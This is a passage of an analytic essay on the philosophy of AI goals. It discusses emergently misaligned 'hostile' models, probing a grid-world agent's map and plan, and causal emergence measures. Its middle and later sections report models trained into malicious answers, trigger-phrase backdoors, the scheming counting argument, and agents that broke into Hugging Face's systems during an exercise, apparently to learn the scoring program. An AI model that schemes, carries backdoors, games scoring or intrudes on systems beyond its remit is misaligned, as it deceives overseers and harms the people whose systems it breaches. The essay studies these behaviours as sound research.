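Kim accepted that multiple realisation rules out a single general reduction of psychology, but thought psychology could still reduce separately for each kind of system. David Lewis had made a similar point with a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" stop contradicting each other once we add "this week" to one and "last week" to the other. In the same way, pain can be one state in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature is a textbook example of reduction, and it also varies between kinds of system. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

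Kim's local reductions have this form:

If X has structure S, then X has trait M if and only if X is in state P.

Each one is a functional reduction like the one that worked for modular addition, limited to one type of system. For hostile models, S would have to be narrower than "Olmo-3.1-32B", because the direction also depended on the content of the fine-tuning data. Kim could accept this, since he expected the relevant types to be narrower than biological species. But Ned Block objected that if psychologists divided mental kinds so finely, they would lose almost all their generalisations. A separate reduction for each dataset would also be of little use to a developer who wants to check a model without knowing its training data.

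In a 1992 paper, Kim also argued that if a trait's realisers have nothing in common, the trait is not a single scientific kind. His example was jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade we have tested was jadeite, the tests give us no reason to expect the same results from nephrite. Likewise, if hostile models differ greatly inside, what we learn from some may not apply to others.

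There is some evidence that someone who studied only one group of these models would make mistakes about the others. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to suggest violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Among the advice models, those trained on subtly wrong answers recommended illegal actions less often than those trained on obviously wrong ones.

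But the groups also have much in common. All of them give malicious answers on subjects absent from their fine-tuning, and none of the models trained on matching correct data do. A remedy can also carry over from one subject to another. After Wang and colleagues briefly trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on correct health advice, only 0.5% of its answers remained misaligned (though *An Emergent Mirage* gives some reason to check whether the length of the examples mattered). "Hostile" therefore seems to name a real but loose kind. We can use it to predict whether a model will give malicious answers better than we can predict which ones. The models may resemble each other because they all learned from human writing, in which bad advice, crime and cruelty often occur together. Networks with different mechanisms could learn the same association.

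### Explanation without a new power

If hostility had a different basis in every model, Putnam's conclusion would hold, and hostility would not be identical with any one lower-level state. But it would not follow that a hostile model has a power that its parts lack. Multiple realisation is about how different systems compare, while an irreducible power concerns the relation between one system and its parts. One mousetrap may use a spring and another a cage, so "mousetrap" does not name a single mechanism, but each trap catches mice entirely by means of its parts. Fodor himself held that every particular mental event is a physical event.

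The steering experiments are consistent with this, because the rest of the network does its usual arithmetic on the changed numbers, as it does after the edits to Othello-GPT. This holds for both directions that Li and colleagues removed from the medical version of Olmo, although removing one made the model less hostile and removing the other made it more hostile.

Multiple realisation does support explanation at a higher level. "It suggested robbing a bank because training on bad advice made it hostile" can be a good explanation for many models, whatever direction is involved in each. By Yablo's standard of proportionality, hostility may even be a better candidate for the cause than the exact weights. People can find and use such explanations without a reduction, just as they could predict the third digit of the emergency call without studying anyone's nerves.

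Measurements inside a network can still improve higher-level explanations. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations, before any fine-tuning, to measure how far each of 822 questions lay from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the data tended to get more hostile answers. The average correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that ranking the questions by distance exactly reversed their ranking by hostility. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out much of the variation between single questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would be. The effect that surprised researchers in 2025 is thus becoming partly predictable,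 without the networks losing any causal power.

### What is it that is hostile?

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave hostile answers about 20% of the time. One person may conclude that the model is hostile, another that it sometimes plays a hostile character, and a third that only some of its conversations are hostile.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, treats the language model as the core component of a larger conversational agent. *Talking About Large Language Models* argues that the model alone only predicts what text is likely to come next, and that if anything has beliefs, it is more likely to be the whole system, including the program that runs the conversation and any connections to the outside world. Shanahan also describes such agents as playing a distribution of characters at once instead of a single fixed one. A helpful adviser or a cynical criminal could answer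 a question about making money, and each token the program picks makes some of these characters more likely and others less likely.

David Chalmers asks instead what a user talks to. The Simons Foundation's announcement of one of his talks, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes it as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires, a question that also arises for the agent in a grid world. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware.

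The entity can be real even if different computers handle different parts of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* gives the example of an online shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world but is still one cart that a customer can fill and empty. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of conversation and leaves out experience. That may be a fair criticism of an account of minds, but it matters less for predicting hostile answers.

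Each choice leads to different predictions:

| What is hostile | What to expect | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Hostile answers at some rate in new conversations, from every copy of the model | Further training |
| The character | Hostile answers whenever the model plays that character | A prompt or an edit that brings back another character |
| The conversation | More hostility later in the same conversation, but not necessarily in others | Starting a new conversation |

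Asking a model only one question per conversation cannot show whether its hostility persists from one answer to the next. Suppose a model gives five answers in each of 100 conversations, and 100 of the 500 answers are hostile. The model might be hostile throughout 20 conversations and friendly throughout the other 80, or each answer might have a 20% chance of being hostile, whatever came before. After one hostile answer, the chance that the next answer in that conversation is hostile is 100% in the first case and 20% in the second.

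The idea of a hostile character has some direct support. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models trained on bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in the intermediate steps they write before answering. But the character does not fully explain the hostility. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, hostility fell sharply as questions became less like the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 across the four models tested. In the models instructed to be evil, the average was only −0.08, and the relation varied greatly from model to model. If fine-tuning had simply switched the models to a general evil character, they should have behaved more like the models instructed to be evil.

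Hostility that depends on a trigger is easier to understand as a trait of the weights. A model that is hostile only when a certain phrase appears has friendly conversations as long as nobody uses the phrase, and its usual character is friendly too. Its weights still dispose it to hostility, much as a tutoring model that refuses to give answers may still be able to add. Developers can create such models by accident. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies developers use. The remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it remained and appeared only in certain contexts, including harmless ones.

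Attributing the hostility to something larger, such as the conversation or the whole system, does not give that larger thing an irreducible power. Its parts include the weights, the text so far, and the program that picks the tokens, with its random numbers. Together, these parts determine the next answer.

The statement that a model "has become hostile after further training" compares the model before and after its weights changed, so it is most naturally about the weights. It does not imply that every character the model plays is hostile, or that a particular conversation will be. A user who gets three hostile answers about computer code should expect more hostility in that conversation if the answers come from a persistent character. Whether to expect it in a new conversation about cooking depends on the weights. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is greater if questions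 about cooking produce activations in the original model similar to those produced by the fine-tuning data.

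## A language-model agent in a grid world: goals as patterns or as inner states

People who say that an agent "wants to finish the task" ascribe a goal to it, and having a goal seems to require more than a tendency to give certain kinds of answers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a description fits one agent. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, then looked in its activations for a map of its surroundings and a plan.

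### Finding the exit

The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It received a square grid as text, one token per square, and had to reach a marked square (here called the exit) by moving up, down, left or right, one square at a time. The whole grid was visible at every step, so the agent needed no memory and the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly. They had also tried hiding part of the grid, but the model kept doubling back and walking into walls, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, headed for dead ends it had already seen.

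The agent had ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floor to mazes without loops. Its score was the share of its moves that lay on a shortest path to the exit. By size, it scored 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. By layout, it scored 100% on open floor and 66.6% in the mazes.

An agent may score low in a maze because it navigates poorly, not because its goal is weak. The team therefore also changed the grids while keeping them equally hard, by mirroring each one, rotating it 90 degrees, flipping it across its diagonal, or swapping the starting square with the exit. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. An agent that had only learned to go right, like the one in CoinRun, would have done much worse on a mirrored grid.

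Objects that look like goals did affect the agent. In one set of grids, it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the exit, and it succeeded in every run. The team then removed the door but left the key. The instructions explained what keys and doors were for, yet the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves, but 75% of them were towards the key.

Another set of grids had two equally short paths to the exit, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference for the key would have taken each path about half the time, unless it had some other habit, such as going up first. The agent reached the exit in 71.4% of these runs and in 75.5% of runs in matching grids without a key, but this difference may be due to chance because there were only 100 pairs of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that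 the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

### A map and a plan in the activations

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before and after it reasoned about a move. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe classified only 39.1% of squares correctly, but a nonlinear probe classified 75.7% correctly. The nonlinear probe nearly always marked the true position of the exit, but it often marked neighbouring squares as the exit too, and it was poor at finding walls. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the exit were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. The probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

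Researchers can use such a map to check whether a bad move was reasonable given what the agent "believed". Suppose the exit is four squares straight above the agent, but the map puts it three squares up and one to the right. A step to the right is then a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were good moves on its map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from a faulty map rather than a missing goal.

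Some of these matches must be luck, because if the exit is anywhere up and to the right on open floor, two of the four possible moves are good whatever its exact position. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map (86.9% versus 82.5%, averaged over the five grid sizes). One would expect the opposite if the probe had recovered everything the agent was using. The team suggests that choosing a single best guess for each position discarded information about the agent's uncertainty. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that every extra position makes more moves count as good.

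A separate probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it (random guessing would give 25%). From the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would give only 0.1%, but that baseline is easy to beat because a route to an exit often repeats the same move. For sequences of five or more moves, predictions were more accurate from the activations before the reasoning than from those after it. The probes seem to recover a rough route before the reasoning, but mainly the next step after it.

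The study gives much less evidence that the agent *uses* the map. The researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the exit was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer, in the positions where the probes had found the map, did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing activations at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid to read. Edits to the board in Othello-GPT had much clearer effects. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not yet established a causal link.

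### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Whether these results show that the agent has the goal of reaching the exit depends on what having a goal requires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer is the least demanding. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well really has beliefs and desires.

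*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that we need the intentional stance for language models. The design stance is enough for hammers and ordinary programs, but knowing about a model's layers or the chips it runs on hardly helps anyone hold a useful conversation with it. The grid agent is a clearer example, because predicting its next move from its weights would take billions of multiplications, while someone who assumes that it wants to reach the exit only has to look at the grid.

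"Real Patterns" (Dennett, 1991) argues that a pattern really exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, even if the description leaves some errors to correct. The agent has four possible moves, so recording each one takes two binary digits, and recording 20 takes 40. If the agent made the one right move 95% of the time, a good code that starts from "it heads for the exit" and then records only the exceptions would need about 7 digits. At 66.6%, its score in the mazes, the code would need about 29. By this standard the goal is a real pattern and not just a useful fiction, even in the mazes, though it is much weaker there. The key adds a second pattern, since "it heads for the exit but tends to stray towards keys" describes some of the runs even more briefly.

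Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this theory to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), interpretationism requires only the right patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole, not consciousness or any particular kind of inner state. The agent could therefore have the goal of reaching the exit even if every probe had failed. The theory also doesn't require irreducible powers, so a Humean can accept it.

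### Goals as dispositions

Dispositionalists say that to want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. In its account of interpretationism, a closely related view, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire and belief, which also refers to dispositions. On his definition, someone who desires P is disposed to do what would tend to bring P about if their beliefs were true. Someone who believes P is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true.

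Interpretationism and dispositionalism differ mainly in emphasis. An interpretationist looks for the best overall explanation of what the agent does, while a dispositionalist asks what it would do in conditions that may never arise. The mirrored and rotated grids are good tests of the agent's disposition to reach the exit, because they show that it heads for the exit wherever the exit is. Like a capability, the disposition needs some causal basis in the agent, but any kind will do. A program with a stored table of the best move for every possible grid would have the disposition too. Its power to produce the moves would come entirely from the table, so dispositionalism doesn't require an irreducible power either.

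Stalnaker's definitions make belief and desire depend on each other, so behaviour usually fits more than one pair of beliefs and desires. An agent that fetches a useless key may want only to reach the exit and believe that the key will help, or it may know that the key is useless and want it anyway. Explaining more clearly that nothing is locked should stop the detour in the first case but not in the second. Further tests can exclude many pairs but seldom leave only one. Arghal and colleagues cite Bellot and colleagues, who proved that there is a limit to what we can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour if its internal model of the world may differ from the world itself.

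The definition also has to allow for the prompt. The agent headed for the exit because it was instructed to, and with different instructions it might well have gone somewhere else. So the weights probably contain a disposition to pursue whatever goal the instructions describe, rather than a standing desire for exits. "It wants to reach the exit" is then true of the model together with its prompt, for as long as the run lasts.

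### Goals as inner states

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that having a goal requires an inner state that stands for what the agent wants and plays the right causal role. On this view, the program with the table would have no goal, because nothing in it stands for being at the exit. Fodor also required representations to have causal powers. So, as with the Othello board, the map must affect what the model does, not just be readable by a probe.

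By this standard, the evidence from the grid study is incomplete. Replacing activations where the probes had found the map did not change the agent's moves. Even if the agent does use the map, the map is more like a belief than a desire, because it shows where things are, and an agent that wanted to avoid the exit could have the same map. A representationalist would also want to find a state that marks the exit as the place to go, and to see the agent head elsewhere when that state is changed. The 11 channels that track the cheese in the maze-solving network are a better candidate for a goal state, since editing even one of them could redirect the agent.

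Some animals may pursue goals without such a state. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe recordings from mouse brains in which cells tracked the animal's progress through a task. They conclude that the mice need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. A representationalist could reply that progress only makes sense relative to some end, so these cells represent the goal indirectly. In the grid agent, too, a record of the distance to the exit might be enough, if the agent used it to choose its moves.

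Representationalism demands more of the inside of the model than the other theories do, but it doesn't demand an irreducible power. Fodor's condition is that the representation has causal powers, not that these go beyond the powers of the activations that make it up. (Whether the activations leave the goal any causal work to do is the question discussed for the CoinRun agent.)

| Theory | What makes "it has the goal of reaching the exit" true | What it requires inside the agent | Irreducible power? |
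|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The goal is part of the best explanation of its behaviour | Nothing in particular | No |
| Dispositionalism | It would act so as to reach the exit in a wide range of conditions | Some causal basis for doing so | No |
| Representationalism | An inner state stands for reaching the exit and guides its moves | A state with the right content and causal role | No |

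### Do language models meet these requirements?

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have inner representations. They argue that some of the models' activations meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation: they carry information about the world, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection through training. Much of the evidence comes from Othello-GPT and the small network that learned modular addition.

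Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about desires inconclusive. For an interpretationist, the best evidence that these systems have desires comes from agents that write software. Such an agent breaks a large job into parts, writes and tests code, and tries something else when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. But they also see reasons for doubt. The agent's objectives come from the user, and it usually starts each session without any memory of earlier ones. Its behaviour may also come from a mix of training text, fine-tuning and instructions rather than a single set of goals.

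The first of these reasons is weak, because a courier gets the address from a customer and still wants to reach it. A lack of memory only limits how long a goal can last. The possibility of a patchwork is more serious. The useless key is a small example of one, since the agent's instructions and training seem to have pushed it toward different actions.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is probably the greatest threat. A model may behave differently after a slight change to the wording of a prompt, which makes it hard to see its actions as means to one end. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals, so an agent playing chess in one conversation has no interest in a poem written in another. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the model's behaviour across conversations. But almost any answer could count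 as an attempt to please somebody, so the second reply would explain something only if it also implied that the model will not do certain things.

The rotated grids show that the agent's behaviour is stable when the layout changes, but they don't test changes in the wording of its instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more experiments of that kind. They also expect representationalists to be able to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's.

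### Desire without consciousness

Some people resist the word "wants" because it suggests that the agent feels something. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that belief and desire can be "metaphysically undemanding". On an account like Fodor's, a desire needs only an inner state with the right content and the usual causal role. Consciousness is much more demanding because it involves having experiences, such as pain or joy. Many theorists think consciousness requires closely integrated representations, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness, and Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that current models have these.

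They also reply to the common remark that a model is "just doing matrix multiplication". Like the redescription fallacy, the remark rests on the assumption that a low-level explanation rules out one in terms of desires. It is also uninformative because it fits every possible output equally well. Saying that the agent wants to reach the exit at least lets us predict that it will go around a new wall.

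Sometimes, however, the two kinds of explanation compete. If a model writes that it feels lonely, the many reports of loneliness in its training text may explain the sentence completely. Training text may also completely explain why the grid agent writes "I want to reach the exit", but a habit of writing such sentences would not explain the agent's success on hundreds of grids.

Grzankowski and colleagues claim that if a model satisfies a plausible undemanding account of desire, we may say that it has desires, as long as we make clear that we mean the word in that sense. They don't claim that any such account is correct. Critics can reply that this makes it too easy to ascribe desires, since we could pick whichever account the model happens to satisfy. That is a good reason to state which account we are using. For someone who thinks that all real wanting is felt, the agent's behaviour and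 its map would not be enough to show that it wants anything, and the question of irreducible powers would arise again about consciousness, the usual candidate for strong emergence. But this would not change predictions of where the agent will go.

### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They discuss a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, on which an agent is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to maximize something. Rajcic and Søgaard think such a measure shows only how well a model fits the agent, and that the result depends on which model the observer chooses.

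Many of their examples concern a mouse looking for cheese. It may want this piece of cheese or any piece, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to its hunger, and it may take the same path in each case. Its goal may also depend partly on things outside the mouse. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese. Similarly, the grid agent might want to reach the exit, reach it by a shortest path, or do what the prompt says, and it would make the same moves on most of the grids.

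These examples show that an agent's goal is often less definite than the phrase "the goal" suggests, but they don't show that goals are up to the observer. Once we have specified a goal and a way of measuring fit, how well that goal predicts the agent's moves is a fact about the agent. For example, the goal of staying away from the exit fits the grid agent badly on any reasonable measure. When two goals lead to the same moves, a new situation may separate them, as the passable wall did for the CoinRun agent.

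Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise the search for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

Another explanation seems at least as likely. A trained network's weights and architecture determine what it does with any input, so if the networks trained on the two tasks behaved differently, their weights must have differed in a way the probes missed. If the networks behaved the same, there was no difference in goals to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the limits of these probes than about whether goals exist inside networks. It also used raw weights, while Arghal and colleagues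 used activations from a single model, where multiple realisation is less of a problem.

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the fragility of probes as a separate objection, and the grid study gives it some support. The linear and nonlinear probes gave very different maps, and the map became harder to recover after the model had reasoned. This fragility matters most to a representationalist, because an interpretationist can attribute the failure to the probe and go on predicting the agent's moves.

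### Would reducing goals make AI safer?

The dispute over what goals are has also come up in the debate about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a "counting argument" for expecting AIs to scheme. According to this argument, few goals would make a model do what its developers want for the reasons they intend, but many others would give it a reason to pretend, because it could pursue them better after training. If all these goals lead to equally good behaviour in training, a schemer may seem the more likely result.

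The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this argument in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They think it depends on goal realism, roughly the view that a goal exists inside an agent, separate from its behaviour, and causes that behaviour. On this view, training gives the network one of many possible goals. They defend goal reductionism, the view that ascribing a goal to a system describes patterns in what it does. They argue that training shapes those patterns directly, so if the training data show helpful behaviour, we should expect a model that has learned from them to behave helpfully, and there is no further inner goal to worry about.

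Belrose and Pope add that goal realism leads to absurd results, and give an example from Fodor. A frog that aims at flies would catch the same food as a frog that aims at small dark moving things. Fodor argued that natural selection could not favour one aim over the other, and concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead reject the idea that each frog must have exactly one of these aims.

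They are right that nobody should assume a goal slot. Nothing in the grid study suggests one, and the useless key is some evidence against it. But their two options leave out a middle position, that a goal can be a real inner state and still reduce to weights and activations, as heat is real and reduces to the motion of molecules. Representationalism is one such view. So one can reject irreducible goals without accepting that goals are only patterns in behaviour.

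Their argument also has a problem with untested situations. Like the frogs' two aims, "go right" and "get the coin" fitted the CoinRun agent's training equally well, and only moving the coin distinguished them. A reductionist can describe this without an inner goal by saying that the agent was disposed to go right even when the coin was elsewhere. But then the patterns that make up a goal must include what the agent *would* do in new situations, and many such patterns are compatible with the same behaviour in training. The counting argument can therefore be restated in terms of dispositions instead of goals. A model could be disposed to behave badly only when its developers are not watching, much as the model with a trigger phrase wrote insecure code only when the phrase appeared.

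Carlsmith's own report is compatible with this. He distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, with a separate goal and a general ability to pursue it, from a "messy" kind in which a tangle of habits and rules of thumb plays the same role. He also gives more weight to a cautious version of the counting argument, which holds that the number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously unless something about training makes it unlikely. Neither point requires goals to be irreducible.

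Belrose and Pope also have an objection that doesn't depend on what goals are. There are far more ways to fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than to fit them and succeed, so a similar counting argument would predict that neural networks never generalise, when in fact they often do. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that one should count settings of the weights instead of possible patterns of behaviour, because simple patterns correspond to many more settings. That may rescue counting in general, but neither counting goals nor reducing them tells us whether scheming or honest behaviour is simpler for a network to learn, which we would then need to know.

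A reduced goal can be just as dangerous as an irreducible one. An agent that reliably gets around obstacles to reach something will also get around the people in its way, whether its goal is a pattern, a disposition or a state of its activations. Reduced goals are also no less useful for predicting behaviour. The prediction that the agent would head for the exit on a rotated grid did not depend on which theory is true. Goal reductionism has the practical benefit of directing researchers to look for evidence in the training data and in behaviour in new conditions, though it gives no reason to expect that evidence to be reassuring.

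### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

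For an interpretationist, this statement is true if an interest in the scoring program explains what the agents did better than an interest in the answers does. The most useful evidence would come from moments when the two interests would lead to different actions, for example if an agent could have copied the answers but kept examining the program instead. Rajcic and Søgaard would ask how finely to describe the motive. If an agent wants to understand the scoring in order to get a high score, "understanding the scorer" and "getting a high score" are both fair descriptions of its goal.

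A dispositionalist would ask what the agents would have done in other circumstances, such as whether they would still have broken in if they had received a full description of the scoring program at the start. Researchers could test this in a sealed copy of the exercise, with the same models and prompts. METR's reading would gain support if the attacks became much rarer, but if they continued, the agents' goal would more likely be the answers or something else.

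A representationalist would look for states that represent the scoring program and guide the agents' actions. The agents' written reasoning is relevant evidence because each passage becomes part of the model's later input and can affect what the agent does next. But a model may write down one reason while something else in its activations determines the action. To test for this, researchers could change the stated reason partway through a run and see whether the later steps change too.

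On all three readings, METR's statement could be true even if the models' weights, inputs and tools supplied all the causal power in the attack. The statement would also be useful to anyone who designs such exercises. Hiding the answers better might prevent another attack if the agents wanted the answers, but probably not if they wanted to know how the scoring worked.

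## Measuring the causal power of wholes: effective information and integrated information

None of the main theories of goals requires an agent to have causal powers that its parts do not supply. Some scientists nevertheless claim that a whole can have more causal power than its parts, and have proposed ways to calculate how much more. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published a measure that compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. Tononi had proposed integrated information theory, an account of consciousness, in 2004. The two proposals share some mathematics, but only integrated information theory implies that a capable computer never really acts.

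### Four states and two

Hoel's measure, effective information, applies to systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to A, B or C, and once in D it stays there.

| Present state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Next is D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
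| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

To calculate the effective information, we imagine putting the system into each state equally often, and ask how much difference our choice makes to what happens next:

1. We average the four rows, which gives every next state a probability of 1/4.
2. We measure how far each row diverges from the average. For each next state, we take its probability in the row, p, and its average probability, m, and calculate p × log₂(p/m). We then add up the results, counting zero wherever p is zero. For A this gives 3 × 1/3 × log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and B and C give the same. For D it gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
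3. We average the four divergences: (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Putting the system into D determines its next state, while putting it into A only rules out D as the next state.

Now we treat A, B and C as a single state, M. Each of the two states, M and D, always leads to itself. The average row is (1/2, 1/2), and each row diverges from it by log₂ 2, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits more than the detailed description has, and Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence.

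### Less noise and less redundancy

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, splits effective information into three terms:

effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂(number of states)

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every next state is always equally likely. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same next state, and 0 if their effects are spread evenly. In the example, the four states have a determinism of 0.41 and no degeneracy, which gives 0.41 × 2 = 0.81 bits. The two states formed by grouping them have a determinism of 1, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 bit. Grouping halves the second factor, but it removes enough noise to raise the total.

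A system without noise can show the same gain. Suppose A, B and C all lead to A with certainty, and D still leads to D. Determinism is now 1 and degeneracy 0.59, so the effective information is again 0.81 bits, and grouping A, B and C again raises it to 1. This version is closer to a language model at temperature zero, whose arithmetic involves no chance but maps many different activations to the same token. According to Hoel, the gain disappears only when each state in the detailed description leads with certainty to a different state.

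The gain is compatible with the parts determining the whole. We derived the two-state table from the four-state table, so anyone who knows the four-state table can predict everything the two-state table predicts. Hoel accepts this and says that the wholes in his examples reduce completely to their parts, but he thinks the gain itself does not reduce. His example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The exact positions of all the particles in the room would predict the reading. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but those exact positions were not, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same one.

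This is close to a numerical version of Yablo's idea that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. But it is not an irreducible causal power, because the parts and their arrangement determine both the coarse description and the size of its advantage.

### Are all states equally likely?

Critics object that effective information depends on treating all states as equally likely. D gets a quarter of our imagined interventions in the four-state description and half in the two-state one. We can instead give D the same share in both descriptions and divide the rest equally among A, B and C.

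| Share of interventions on D | Four states | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Either way, the gain disappears. This holds in general because effective information is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Grouping states cannot increase mutual information if the probabilities stay the same, so the extra 0.19 bits come from intervening on D more often.

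Hoel replies that interventions at one scale should not depend on the scale below. Someone who tests whether a switch controls a light tries "on" and "off" equally often, regardless of how many atoms each involves. This is sensible advice for running an experiment, but it means that the original measure partly reflects how we choose to test the system.

Hoel's 2025 revision drops the term for the number of states and uses only determinism minus degeneracy. In the example, grouping the states raises this measure from 0.41 to 1. If D gets a quarter of the interventions in both descriptions, the measure still rises, from 0.41 to 0.81, which supports his claim that it doesn't need the disputed assumption. However, the effective information in that case is 0.81 bits for both descriptions, and only its maximum changes, from 2 bits to 1. So the coarser description has less noise and redundancy for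 its size, but grouping the states has not added any influence.

Hoel also offers a version based on sufficiency, the probability of an effect given its cause, and necessity, which is high when the effect is unlikely without that cause. The sufficiency of being in A for being in B next is only one-third, while the sufficiency of being in M for being in M next is 1. That difference is real, but "in A, B or C" is a vaguer outcome than "in B" and therefore easier to guarantee.

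The revised method also adds up the contributions of scales along a path from detailed to coarse. The old measure picked out one best scale and could exclude the most detailed one altogether, which Hoel now calls counterintuitive. Under the revised method, the detailed description of the four-state system contributes 0.41, grouping A with B adds 0.17, and adding C to the group contributes the remaining 0.42. Hoel calls a system complex when many scales contribute to the total.

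The choice of grouping also matters. Pairing A with B and C with D would leave only 0.08 bits of effective information, and the revision would reject this grouping because C and D behave differently. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) conclude that any claim of emergence must name a grouping and the property it improves. In one of their examples, reducing a polygon from 81 corners to 9 improved one measure of symmetry but worsened another.

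### Trying the measures on neural networks

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that effective information could measure causal effects in neural networks. It also describes the Neural Information Squeezer, a network that searches data for groupings with high effective information. This network is a tool for studying other systems, so its success is not evidence about its own causal power.

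Searching every possible grouping of states is infeasible for anything like a language model. There are 15 ways to group four states and 4,140 ways to group eight, and a network of only ten on-off units has 1,024 states. Hoel proposes shortcuts, but they only estimate the result.

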